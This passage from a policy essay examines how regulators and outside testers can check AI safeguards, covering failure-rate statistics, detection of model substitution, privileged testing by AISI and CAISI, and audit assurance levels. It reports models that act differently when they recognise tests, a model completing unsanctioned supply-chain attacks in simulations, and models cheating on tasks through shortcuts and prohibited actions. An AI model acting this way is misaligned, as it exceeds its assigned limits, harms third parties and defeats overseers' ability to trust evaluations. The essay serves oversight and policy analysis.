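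Some products reveal a little more. Anthropic's API, for example, names the classifier responsible for a block. Labels like these would show the official that in system C the model refused 600 requests and the filter stopped 380, but the official would still need to know the order of the layers to interpret these counts. If system C's filter screened requests before they reached the model, and caught the same 95%, it would stop 950 and the model would refuse 30 of the remaining 50. The model would then appear to contribute very little, even though it refuses 60% of the requests it receives in either order.

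### What a clean result proves

An official who finds no harmful answers can't conclude that the failure rate is zero. If each request has probability *p* of producing a harmful answer, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate of about 3/*n*.

If 100 tests produce no harmful answers, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 1,000 such tests it could be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 harmful answers if users sent a million requests of the same kind. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a harmful answer. A result of 20 failures in 1,000 tests also leaves uncertainty, because the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.2% to 3.1%.

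These limits apply only if the tests are independent, and adversarial requests usually aren't, because testers tend to try many versions of a few ideas. If the 1,000 requests consist of 20 ideas, each reworded 50 times, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the official has in effect run only 20 tests. The limit then rises from 0.3% to about 14%.

Attackers also learn from each refusal and share what works, and they need only one wording that works reliably. The official's failure rate is an average over the official's own requests, so it can be very low even if a jailbreak that the official may not have tried works every time.

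The system can also change during the test. OpenAI can move an account it considers risky to a stricter refusal boundary. An official whose first 50 requests looked alarming might then spend the other 950 testing a version that most users don't have, which would make the result too favourable.

### Why Casper and colleagues want deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to see inside the system. One reason it gives is that outsiders cannot study input and output filters separately from the model. Another is that queries can show that a failure exists but, without further assumptions, no finite number of them can rule one out.

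Testers can't try every request, so they have to guess which ones are worth trying. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that this approach misses unusual failures such as jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying flaw. Testers can ask the model why it gave an answer, but its explanation may not match how it reached that answer.

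They give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might worry that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. With black-box access, the auditor can compare answers to many pairs of users and perhaps find no difference. With access to the model's internal activations, the auditor could also test whether any classifier can recover the user's politics from them. If none could, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics.

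The paper therefore calls for "white-box" access to weights and activations, including the ability to fine-tune the model. It also calls for "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results. When Google lobbied the EU over the AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as auditing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

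The paper's argument is strongest where an auditor wants assurance that a failure won't happen. It is less clear how much assurance white-box methods can currently provide, since the paper itself says that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect and hard to apply to large systems. Many questions about safeguards also don't require the weights. For example, an official can tell system A from system C using only the result of a test with the filter switched off.

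### Which model is answering?

An outsider may not know which model produced an answer. Fable 5's app sends some blocked requests to an older model and labels the result, but a service could do the same without a label. Researchers have developed statistical tests to detect such substitutions, mainly using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run for comparison.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the official weights and one from the service under test. Their measure counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position, and then calculates:

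distance = (average matches within set 1) + (average matches within set 2) − 2 × (average matches between the sets)

If the same model wrote both sets, the three averages should be roughly equal and the distance close to zero. If answers matched in an average of 12 out of 50 positions within each set but only 9 between the sets, the distance would be 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To see whether chance could explain a distance that large, the researchers repeated the calculation many times with two sets that both came from the official weights.

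In simulations, the researchers ran the test with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, allowing false alarms 5% of the time. The median chance of detecting an altered model was 77.4%, with alterations including watermarks and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save computing. The test always detected when one model was replaced with another, except within Meta's Llama family, where it succeeded about three-quarters of the time.

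Researchers tested 31 commercial services from nine companies that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. With the test's false-alarm rate set at 1%, fewer than one would be expected to differ by chance. Each audit cost under a dollar. Some services differed from the official weights as much as a completely different model would, but the test couldn't show whether the cause was substitution, quantization or a faulty setting.

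#### Partial substitution

A service that wanted to save money without being caught could send only some requests to a cheaper model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance when a quantized version supplied 20% of the answers. They also trained classifiers to recognise quantized models by their writing, but these scored around 50%, the same as guessing. In earlier work, similar classifiers had distinguished unrelated models with about 98% accuracy. Asking a model its name didn't help much either, because a system prompt can make it give a different one.

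*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, reports better results. Its method runs the claimed model locally to measure each token's surprisal, which is higher for less probable tokens. It adds up these values for each answer, subtracts the total expected if the claimed model had written the text, and divides by the standard deviation. An answer that scores above 3 is considered atypical.

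Honest services also produce unusual text because they choose different sampling settings, so the method first adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch of answers, then counts those that are still atypical. The alarm threshold was between five and eight atypical answers in a batch of 200, depending on the model and the type of request.

Across 26 honest services running two open-weight models, the method's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When another model supplied 10% of the answers, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. With long answers, it caught that substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the previous release answered a quarter of requests.

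Mei and colleagues report that two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, never detected 10% substitution when they had to tolerate the same range of honest settings. The comparison deserves some caution because Mei's team adapted the older tests itself. An alarm also doesn't prove dishonesty, since one service that openly adds its own system prompt triggered it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

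#### Unofficial resellers

Substitution is a more immediate concern with unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 of these services, which sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 in places where the developers don't. They found the services' addresses in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints (separate points of access to a model) at three services, and 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's answers with those of known models.

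On a test of medical questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84%, while the versions sold under that name by the three resellers scored around 37%. Harmfulness scores also varied, from slightly below the official model's to nearly twice as high. A regulator that bought access through a reseller could therefore blame a developer for the behavior of another company's model. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of which model is running but doesn't prove it.

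#### Models that nobody outside can run

These tests are hard to apply to Fable 5 or Astra because outsiders don't have the weights and so have no independent reference. They can still compare the product's current outputs with its earlier ones.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes in models by sending the letter "x" every hour and recording the log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each possible next token. Over more than four months, they followed 189 endpoints at ten providers and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Hourly checks of one endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

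Companies can prevent this kind of monitoring by withholding log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI services, returned them. According to Cai and colleagues, Anthropic's API did not return them in March 2025.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that uses only text. The researchers look for prompts where two next tokens are almost equally likely. At the lowest temperature setting, a model chooses its most likely token, so a tiny change in the weights can switch its choice from one token to the other. The researchers applied the method to 131 endpoints and reported that it cost a thirtieth as much as comparable text-only methods.

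Change detection is most useful to a regulator as a reason to question the company. If testing detects a change on 12 March, the result can't show whether the company retrained the model, edited a system prompt or replaced hardware, but an official could cite the date in a formal request for information.

These methods would probably miss a change to a safety filter, because the letter "x" should not trigger a classifier for biological weapons. To track the filter, an official would need to send the same set of borderline and dangerous requests at intervals. If system C's filter weakened from 95% to 90%, repeating the 1,000 requests would probably reveal the rise from 20 harmful answers to 40. With only 100 requests, the expected rise from two to four would be indistinguishable from chance.

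#### Identifying a filter

Some researchers have tried to identify the filter itself, also called a guardrail. The method in *Peering Behind the Shield* (2025) starts with a candidate guardrail and tests whether a product uses it or something derived from it. One test checks whether the guardrail screens requests, and another checks whether it screens answers. The tester doesn't need to know which model the product runs.

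This kind of test could help a regulator check a company's claim to use a particular published filter. It would be less useful with Anthropic or OpenAI, which use their own classifiers, because outsiders have no copy to compare against. Identifying a filter also doesn't reveal the threshold its operator chose or how often it misses a harmful answer.

#### Proof from hardware

Cai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no software-only method could reliably expose a provider determined to cheat. Mei and colleagues have since made detection more likely for open-weight models, but their method still needs the weights and, when answers are long, nearly always misses one close substitute. Cai and colleagues' alternative is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can certify which code and weights it is running. In their trial with a small Llama model, using this environment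 reduced total output by less than 3% when the system handled 64 requests at once.

A developer could in principle run its filters in the same environment and certify them too. Regulators would then have to trust the chip maker instead of taking the developer's word. But the developer would have to cooperate, so this would no longer be outside testing.

### When the model recognises a test

Test results also mislead if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Apollo Research could read Astra's suspicions in its reasoning, but an ordinary customer doesn't see the full reasoning and would be less likely to notice them.

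Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of the dangerous requests it classifies as real and to none it classifies as tests. If it classifies half of an official's 1,000 requests as tests, the official will see about ten harmful answers and report a rate of 1%. If it classifies 90% as tests, the official will see about two and report 0.2%. A larger sample would make these wrong figures look more precise. Testing could also overstate the rate, if a model answers more freely when a request appears to have no real consequences.

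The company's software might also detect a test. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could identify well-known test questions, or repeated prompts, and send only those to the model it advertises. They don't accuse any company of doing this. The cheapest monitoring methods would be especially easy to spot because they send prompts that few real customers would, such as the letter "x" every hour.

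Test requests that resemble ordinary use are harder to recognise as tests. Mei and colleagues drew many of their requests from real conversations with chatbots and needed only one answer to each. Realistic examples of dangerous requests are harder to obtain, and a tester who writes very convincing ones will look more like an attacker.

### Account bans and legal risk

A developer has good reason to ban an account that sends 1,000 dangerous requests, and may not be able to tell that it belongs to a researcher. If the ban comes after 300 tests without a safeguard failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, compared with 0.3% after all 1,000. Testers who fear a ban may also avoid the most dangerous subjects, which are the ones a regulator most needs to know about.

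Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, interviewed researchers and examined the policies of six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They found that researchers could lose their accounts when developers enforced terms of service, and that few developers had an adequate appeals process. The companies' promises of legal protection might also be too weak to reassure researchers. Most developers gave too little information about model versions and filters for others to repeat an experiment.

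Earlier that year, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre and colleagues, had proposed a remedy. Companies would promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and disclose vulnerabilities responsibly. They would also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, and independent bodies such as universities would help decide who qualifies. Both promises matter because an automated suspension can stop a test even when the company has no plans to sue.

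The EU Code of Practice has since adopted part of this idea by banning retaliation against outside evaluators, but the ban doesn't protect everyone who might want to test a product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) still listed safe harbours among the steps policymakers and developers needed to take. It recommends making the protection depend on auditors following established good practice, and avoiding a gap in liability.

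A researcher studying how the public product responds needs an ordinary account and a promise that the company won't close it. Programmes for vetted users, such as OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, serve a different purpose, because their members get looser safeguards.

### What outside testing does well

Unlike a system card, black-box testing lets outsiders choose the questions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum any audit needs, because it gives concrete evidence about the system being tested. Testers can repeat their queries cheaply and apply the same method to systems with very different designs. Contrary to the paper's claim, the results are not guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, because models can recognise tests and safeguards can differ between accounts.

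Outside testers examine the whole product, including its system prompt and filters, rather than just the model that a developer tested in isolation. They can also find failures that the developer missed. Researchers outside OpenAI got ChatGPT to reveal its training data, and Gao and colleagues found 11 services that departed from Meta's weights when only two of the nine companies disclosed any change that would affect answers. A single reproducible failure disproves a claim that a safeguard always works, and the developer can check the transcript against its logs.

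Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend continuous automated monitoring of the parts that change fastest. They regard tests of public products as valuable but insufficient.

Such tests are more informative when a regulator also has the developer's figures. Suppose a confidential report states that a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and that a filter stops 95% of the remaining harmful answers. An official who sends 1,000 similar requests should expect about five harmful answers. If the reported rates are right and failures are independent, the chance of getting 20 or more is less than one in a million. The developer might reply that the official's requests were harder than its own, which the official could check by asking for the original requests and sending those.

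## What testers with privileged access have learned

Testers who can switch off a developer's filter can find out whether a product is safe because of its model or only because of the filter. They could not learn this from ordinary requests, however many they sent. A few government institutes and private organisations, none of them regulators, get this kind of access. They have found serious flaws, and one of their results conflicts with the developer's own tests. But developers decide who gets access and can limit what testers publish.

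### How testers get in

The US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, which has since been renamed, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements set terms for access to major new models before and after release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

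The institute is now CAISI, and by May 2026 it had agreements with five developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but did not list the models or give any results. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from elsewhere in government can take part.

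In late 2024, AISI tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with the American institute. It has since examined an unreleased snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 for misalignment and attacked the monitors that developers use internally. AISI is one of the largest testers. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. They estimated that METR had 21 to 50 employees, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and the whole field of dedicated safety evaluation had only a few hundred.

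Private evaluators negotiate each job separately. Their contracts, which are usually confidential, settle what they may test, what access they get and what they may publish. They rarely have more than a few weeks with a model and often only days. The deepest access that Brundage and colleagues knew of, for government and private testers alike, consisted of:

- use of the model through an API, including a helpful-only version;
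- its chain of thought;
- a limited number of internal documents;
- one staff interview;
- private assurances from the company about specific claims.

This access is much more than a customer gets, but it excludes the training data and the model's internal activations. Even the chain of thought may come as a few fixed examples instead of a record for each request.

### ChatGPT Agent and a one-day fix

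In July 2025, CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could operate a browser and other software for a customer. It used that access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. According to the account OpenAI published that September, CAISI found two new security flaws. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the customer on websites they had logged in to. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

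One day is very quick compared with the 90 days that passed before OpenAI dealt with the leak of ChatGPT's training data. But the leak may have been harder to fix, so the comparison doesn't prove that companies respond faster to governments than to academics. The one day is also counted only from when CAISI reported the flaws, so it doesn't show how long customers had already been exposed.

A regulator that opened an account a week later would have found the product repaired, with no trace of the flaws. CAISI or OpenAI could have told the regulator about them, but neither was legally required to.

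### Astra with its classifiers off

In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software to reach the people who rely on it. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to The Next Web, Astra completed an attack on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

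OpenAI said its own alignment tests showed that Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. On 9 September, it added a warning to Astra's system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". AISI then published results from a setting where failures were frequent. These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because a model can respect a boundary in one setting and cross it in another.

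The security company Socket drew a similar conclusion about OpenAI's tests in a blog post, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Socket accepted that Astra had behaved better in the settings OpenAI tested, but did not accept that the model would respect its limits everywhere.

#### Willingness and skill

The number of attacks a model completes depends on both its willingness to attack and its skill. Suppose Sol and Astra each attempted an attack in 40% of runs. If Sol succeeded in about 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%, they would complete attacks in roughly 6% and 29% of runs, even though they were equally willing to attack.

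Astra does seem to be much more skilled. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the private testing company Irregular, found that Astra's success rate on the easier of a set of real-world hacking tasks was 63%, up from 14% for Sol. But AISI's summary refers to more frequent "attack activity", which suggests that part of the difference may come from a greater willingness to attack. The number of attempts, including failed ones, would help distinguish skill from willingness. A regulator would want to know this because a developer might respond to greater willingness with more alignment training, and to greater skill with tighter limits on access.

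#### What the result leaves open about the public product

AISI measured the 29.2% rate in a simulation where an attack was possible, without the classifiers that OpenAI puts around the product, so it does not estimate how often Astra attacks someone when a customer uses it. With the classifiers on, the rate would have been about 3% if they stopped 90% of the completed attacks, and about 26% if they stopped only 10%, perhaps because the activity resembled normal software work. Repeating the simulation with the classifiers on would show which figure is closer, although the result would still come from a simulation.

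AISI has acknowledged this limit in other work. In an earlier set of tests, it turned off the classifiers and gave the models open internet access. It described these tests as "not reflective" of how the public accesses the models, and said it uses such conditions to find out what a model can really do.

The result is still useful to a regulator because it shows how much depends on the safeguards that AISI removed. Vetted security professionals and a developer's own staff may use models with fewer safeguards than the public does. For each group, an official could ask which safeguards remain and whether anyone has run the simulation with only those in place.

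### What a final score can hide

Testers who keep full records can also find out how a model got its score. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes AISI tests in which models had to find hidden text by exploiting security flaws. All five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes used shortcuts or prohibited actions instead of solving the task as intended. A tester who recorded only whether a model found the text would count these runs as successes, could overrate the model's hacking skill, and would miss the evidence that it breaks rules.

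Too small a token budget can make a test just as misleading. AISI had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network and measured how far they got as they processed more text. AISI's published results show the models still making progress as the budget rose, in some cases up to 100 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have underrated them. AISI also stated how many runs it gave each model, usually between five and 15, so readers can see that the averages rest on small samples.

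### METR's review of a risk report

Privileged access can also mean reading a company's argument instead of attacking its model. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harmful actions the models might take on their own initiative. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible, and asked METR to review the report.

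According to Brundage and colleagues, METR examined Anthropic's methods, test results, deployment information and descriptions of its safeguards. METR broadly agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning. These disagreements, which a pass mark could not have shown, give an official specific points to raise with the company.

METR has also read an unredacted safety document and said publicly whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. Such a review could help officials in California, who may at first see only a redacted framework. A reviewer who has read both versions can tell them whether the company removed a working jailbreak or only something embarrassing.

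Such a review is limited because much of the evidence comes from the company. METR could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its test results, but it couldn't rule out tests that Anthropic had left out. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first real audits of a frontier developer. Three of METR's staff contributed to their paper, so this judgement is not entirely disinterested, though the paper places the review at only the lowest of its four levels.

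### Where the findings go

CAISI's agreements support sharing information and prompting voluntary improvements, and national security experts from across the US government advise on its evaluations. Neither CAISI nor these experts regulate frontier AI developers, because no federal law assigns anyone that role. A finding can therefore reach the company's engineers and the intelligence agencies without reaching an official who could impose a fine.

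The EU's AI Office has legal powers but no automatic right to see what the British or American institutes find. The European Commission belongs to an international network of testing institutes, but the network discusses methods and runs joint exercises, which is very different from giving the Commission a confidential report on Astra. The Office would probably do better to ask the developer. Under Article 91 it could request the reports that OpenAI received from AISI and CAISI, if it needed them to assess compliance. If OpenAI replied that its agreements forbid disclosure or that some of the material is classified, the Office could ask for OpenAI's own list of the flaws that outsiders reported and when it fixed them.

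Some secrecy protects the tests, because developers can train their models on any questions an institute publishes, which would make later scores less meaningful. But this doesn't explain why an institute would withhold the name of the model, the number of days it had for testing or its general conclusion. Brundage and colleagues describe public reporting on government tests as uncommon, and single out AISI for publishing a relatively large amount about its methods and findings.

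#### How the US government cleared GPT-5.6

In June 2026, the US government used its access to influence who could use an OpenAI model. WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reported that the company had restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 unnamed customers at the administration's request. Tech Brew's *OpenAI's government chaperone* described a company memo in which chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the government would approve access "customer by customer". The executive order behind the cybersecurity review described the review as voluntary.

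OpenAI objected to making this the normal process. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, described it as "No law. No process. No oversight."

By early July, critics were asking how officials had decided the model was safe enough for wider release. CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch article about the lack of transparency in how the government evaluates and approves advanced models, including Sol and Anthropic's Fable. One of the research centre's analysts contributed to the article.

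Anthropic took Fable 5 offline after the administration barred foreign nationals from using it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said he had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found no risks that other public models didn't also present. Officials may have had better evidence, perhaps from classified tests, or they may have overreacted. Outsiders couldn't tell which because they couldn't see the basis for the decision. The government could have published a short statement of which version it tested, which risks it looked for and why it reached its decision. That would have given critics something specific to dispute, and need not have helped an attacker.

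### When developers withhold access

A developer can end a voluntary arrangement by not sending the next model. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September 2026. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that AISI did not get to test the model before release, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The article cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had given access to similar American organisations. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also reported that the company had declined to submit the model.

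Anthropic did not reply to IT Pro's request for an explanation. Some British officials reportedly saw a wider protectionist shift among American companies. The UK government was milder in public, stressing that AISI still worked with Anthropic and had just tested Astra before its release.

Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that AISI would not get to test either company's next models. The reports linked this to a White House request that American testing come first. If the reports are right, the developers may have been willing to cooperate, and AISI's access depended on a foreign government as well as on the companies.

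*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) describes AISI's 4 August report that models under test had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against outside systems. OpenAI attributed two of them to its GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves 17 for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Four weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5's successor without AISI's tests. An American policy could explain that decision just as well as retaliation could, but an evaluator that relied on Anthropic's goodwill could reasonably wonder whether it would lose access after its next critical report.

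The gap also interrupts a series of measurements. Without a test of Mythos 5.1 under the same conditions, AISI can't show whether Anthropic has reduced the behaviour seen in Mythos 5.

Even a national security agency can lose access to a model it is testing. Tech Brew reported that the US National Security Agency was testing Mythos when Anthropic took it offline in June to comply with the ban on foreign users.

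### What evaluators say about their work

Evaluators described problems before most of these agreements existed. For *Under the radar?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 16 experts, including four employees of companies that develop generative AI. The interviewees disagreed about how to evaluate models. One company employee said that pressure to release models quickly made it harder to insist on proper evaluation.

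The paper by Brundage and colleagues is more recent, and many of its contributors work for organisations that test frontier models. Where they could find no published source, they relied on their own experience. They complain of API faults that appear only after hours of testing, and of limits on how many requests they can send. Developers update models during a test, which can make earlier results useless. Providers may also switch to a weaker or compressed version when their servers are busy, without telling the tester. Testers with privileged access can therefore be as unsure as ordinary customers about which model is answering.

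They also report that companies often won't promise not to train on the evaluation data. If an evaluator sends its best questions, the company may train its next model on them.

The paper surveys current practice under seven headings. An appendix expands these to nine by separating scale from independence and adding the maturity of the field.

| Heading | Practice at the end of 2025 | Problem for an official reading the results |
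|---|---|---|
| Reporting | System cards often omit methods and sometimes the evaluator's name | Nobody to question about the test |
| Access | Most evaluators get only what customers get | The model and its filters look like one system |
| Rigour | Effort varies widely; few publish the threats they have in mind | No way to tell whether the test matched the danger |
| Standardisation | Confidential contracts, each with its own terms | Results from two companies may not be comparable |
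| Continuous monitoring | One-off tests | The product may have changed since |
| Scope | Mostly models, with little on company practices | Little evidence on account checks or release decisions |
| Scale and independence | A few developers take part, by choice | Missing companies, and possibly softened criticism |

People who audit AI companies stand to gain from selling more audits, so their complaints warrant some scepticism. But several of the complaints fit other evidence, such as Apollo Research's caveats about its three days with Astra. AISI's experience with Mythos 5.1 also shows how easily a tester can lose access.

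### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much readers can rely on an audit, because "independently tested" can mean anything from three days with an API to years inside a company.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | Feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions through an API, with classifiers on or off; chain of thought; some documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
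| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of internals; sample training and test logs; safety documents; interviews across the company | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Weights, training data and relevant communications; authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus surprise inspections and checks on hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

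Suppose a developer claims that its biology classifier stops 95% of harmful answers. An AAL-1 auditor could test the model with the classifier on and off, but would largely take the company's word that customers get the same version. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests, which could reveal that it had published only favorable results, and would check that the audited model matched the deployed one. An AAL-3 auditor would see a change to the classifier's threshold soon after it happened. An AAL-4 auditor would assume that the company might be running a second, hidden system and would look for it in records of computing use. This last level is modeled on the verification of arms control treaties.

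Only AAL-1 had working examples when the paper appeared. The estimated date for AAL-2 has passed, but it depended on companies and funders investing in standard methods and in ways to protect secrets. The dates for the top two levels are guesses, and the paper more or less describes them that way. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

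The levels also guard against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which a correct finding about one part of a company leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole. An auditor might correctly find that Fable 5's classifiers work well, and a reader might then assume that Anthropic's systems are safe, although Mythos 5 has the same weights and fewer restrictions. The auditor could also miss an internal model, or a poorly guarded server from which someone could steal the weights. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

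Audits at the lower levels should be affordable, since a $1 million audit costs less than 1% of what it takes to build a leading model. Finding auditors will be harder, because the few hundred people who do this work already have more requests than they can handle properly, or will if audits become routine.

Companies also worry that deeper access will lead to leaks. Other industries use "clean teams", small groups that may examine a company's secrets but take no part in decisions where they could exploit them. Anthropic and AISI have tried a technical alternative, a protected area of a chip in which each side's material stays hidden from the other. So far they have used it only on small systems not in commercial use.

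### Lessons from aircraft and accounting

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had gradually let Boeing do more of its own certification, and Boeing itself certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests inside the company, but in internal surveys cited by Brundage and colleagues, 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

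The FAA can ground an aircraft, but Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for compulsory CAISI evaluations would not let CAISI block a release. The developer could release the model if the evaluators missed their deadline, so a staff shortage at CAISI would weaken the rule. A few days later, Anthropic proposed a regime closer to the FAA's, in which the government could stop or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. This power would give developers more reason to cooperate, but a mistaken test result would also do much more harm.

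Auditors can have a financial reason to go easy on the companies that pay them. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001. Enron paid the firm $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a harsh audit could have cost Andersen both fees. AI evaluators rarely earn such sums from a developer, but they need its permission to test its next model, and losing that access could hurt them just as much.

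Audits also have a poor record of catching deliberate fraud, though the public tends to assume they rule it out. An AI company could create the same false impression by advertising an AAL-1 review as an independent audit. Publishing the level with the result would make this harder.

AI auditors could copy one rule from accounting almost unchanged. When a client refuses to provide evidence without a good reason, the auditor can say so in the report and draw an unfavourable conclusion. The reasoning is the same as in Grossman's example of the unlabelled box, where buyers assume the worst about what a seller doesn't disclose. It works better in an audit than in the market for AI models, because the auditor knows which evidence the company refused to provide.

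Khan also objects that the yearly private audits OpenAI proposes would check whether a company had followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions justified. Khan suggests that because there are only roughly five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be quicker to set up and more independent than a new private industry. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to match private salaries and keep up with the technology. The size of AISI's technical staff suggests that a government can hire experts if it spends enough, though the report on Mythos 5.1 shows that experts can do little without access.

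### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, less than two weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could avoid several problems with short visits. They would be there when staff changed a classifier or argued about a release, and would not need a new invitation for each model.

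How much testers learned would depend on what the company let them see. If they could open any log and question any employee, they could provide assurance close to AAL-3. If they worked with one safety team and saw only the documents it chose to share, their findings would be no more reliable than an AAL-1 review, however long they stayed. They would especially need access to internal models, because regulators get so little information about them under the law.

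Embedded evaluators on the developer's payroll face the pressure that Boeing staff described, and those whose employer depends on the developer for income face a weaker form of it. Brundage and colleagues would require payment from another source at AAL-3. They suggest insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator, but don't recommend one because there is little evidence on how well these work. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. These would matter even more for embedded evaluators, who could spend years working beside possible future employers.

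An embedded evaluator's usefulness to a regulator would depend on whom she could report to. Suppose she notices that the company has loosened the same classifier five times since its last Model Report. If she can tell only the company's managers, they may fix the problem, but the AI Office will know no more than before. If she can publish, the company may show her less. Reporting confidentially to the regulator would avoid most of that difficulty, although managers might still be wary of her. At a minimum, her contract should let her answer a regulator's questions without the company's permission.

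## What leaks, product failures and lawsuits revealed

Without evaluators inside the companies, outsiders have mostly learned about hidden changes to consumer chatbots because users noticed odd answers, a journalist obtained a document or a family sued. Five cases from 2025 have a reasonable public record. In the quickest, the company explained a secret change the day after it happened, while in the slowest, almost 15 months passed before a published test showed how much worse a model did in long conversations. The companies often gave explanations afterwards, but mostly decided for themselves what to include.

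### The flattering GPT-4o

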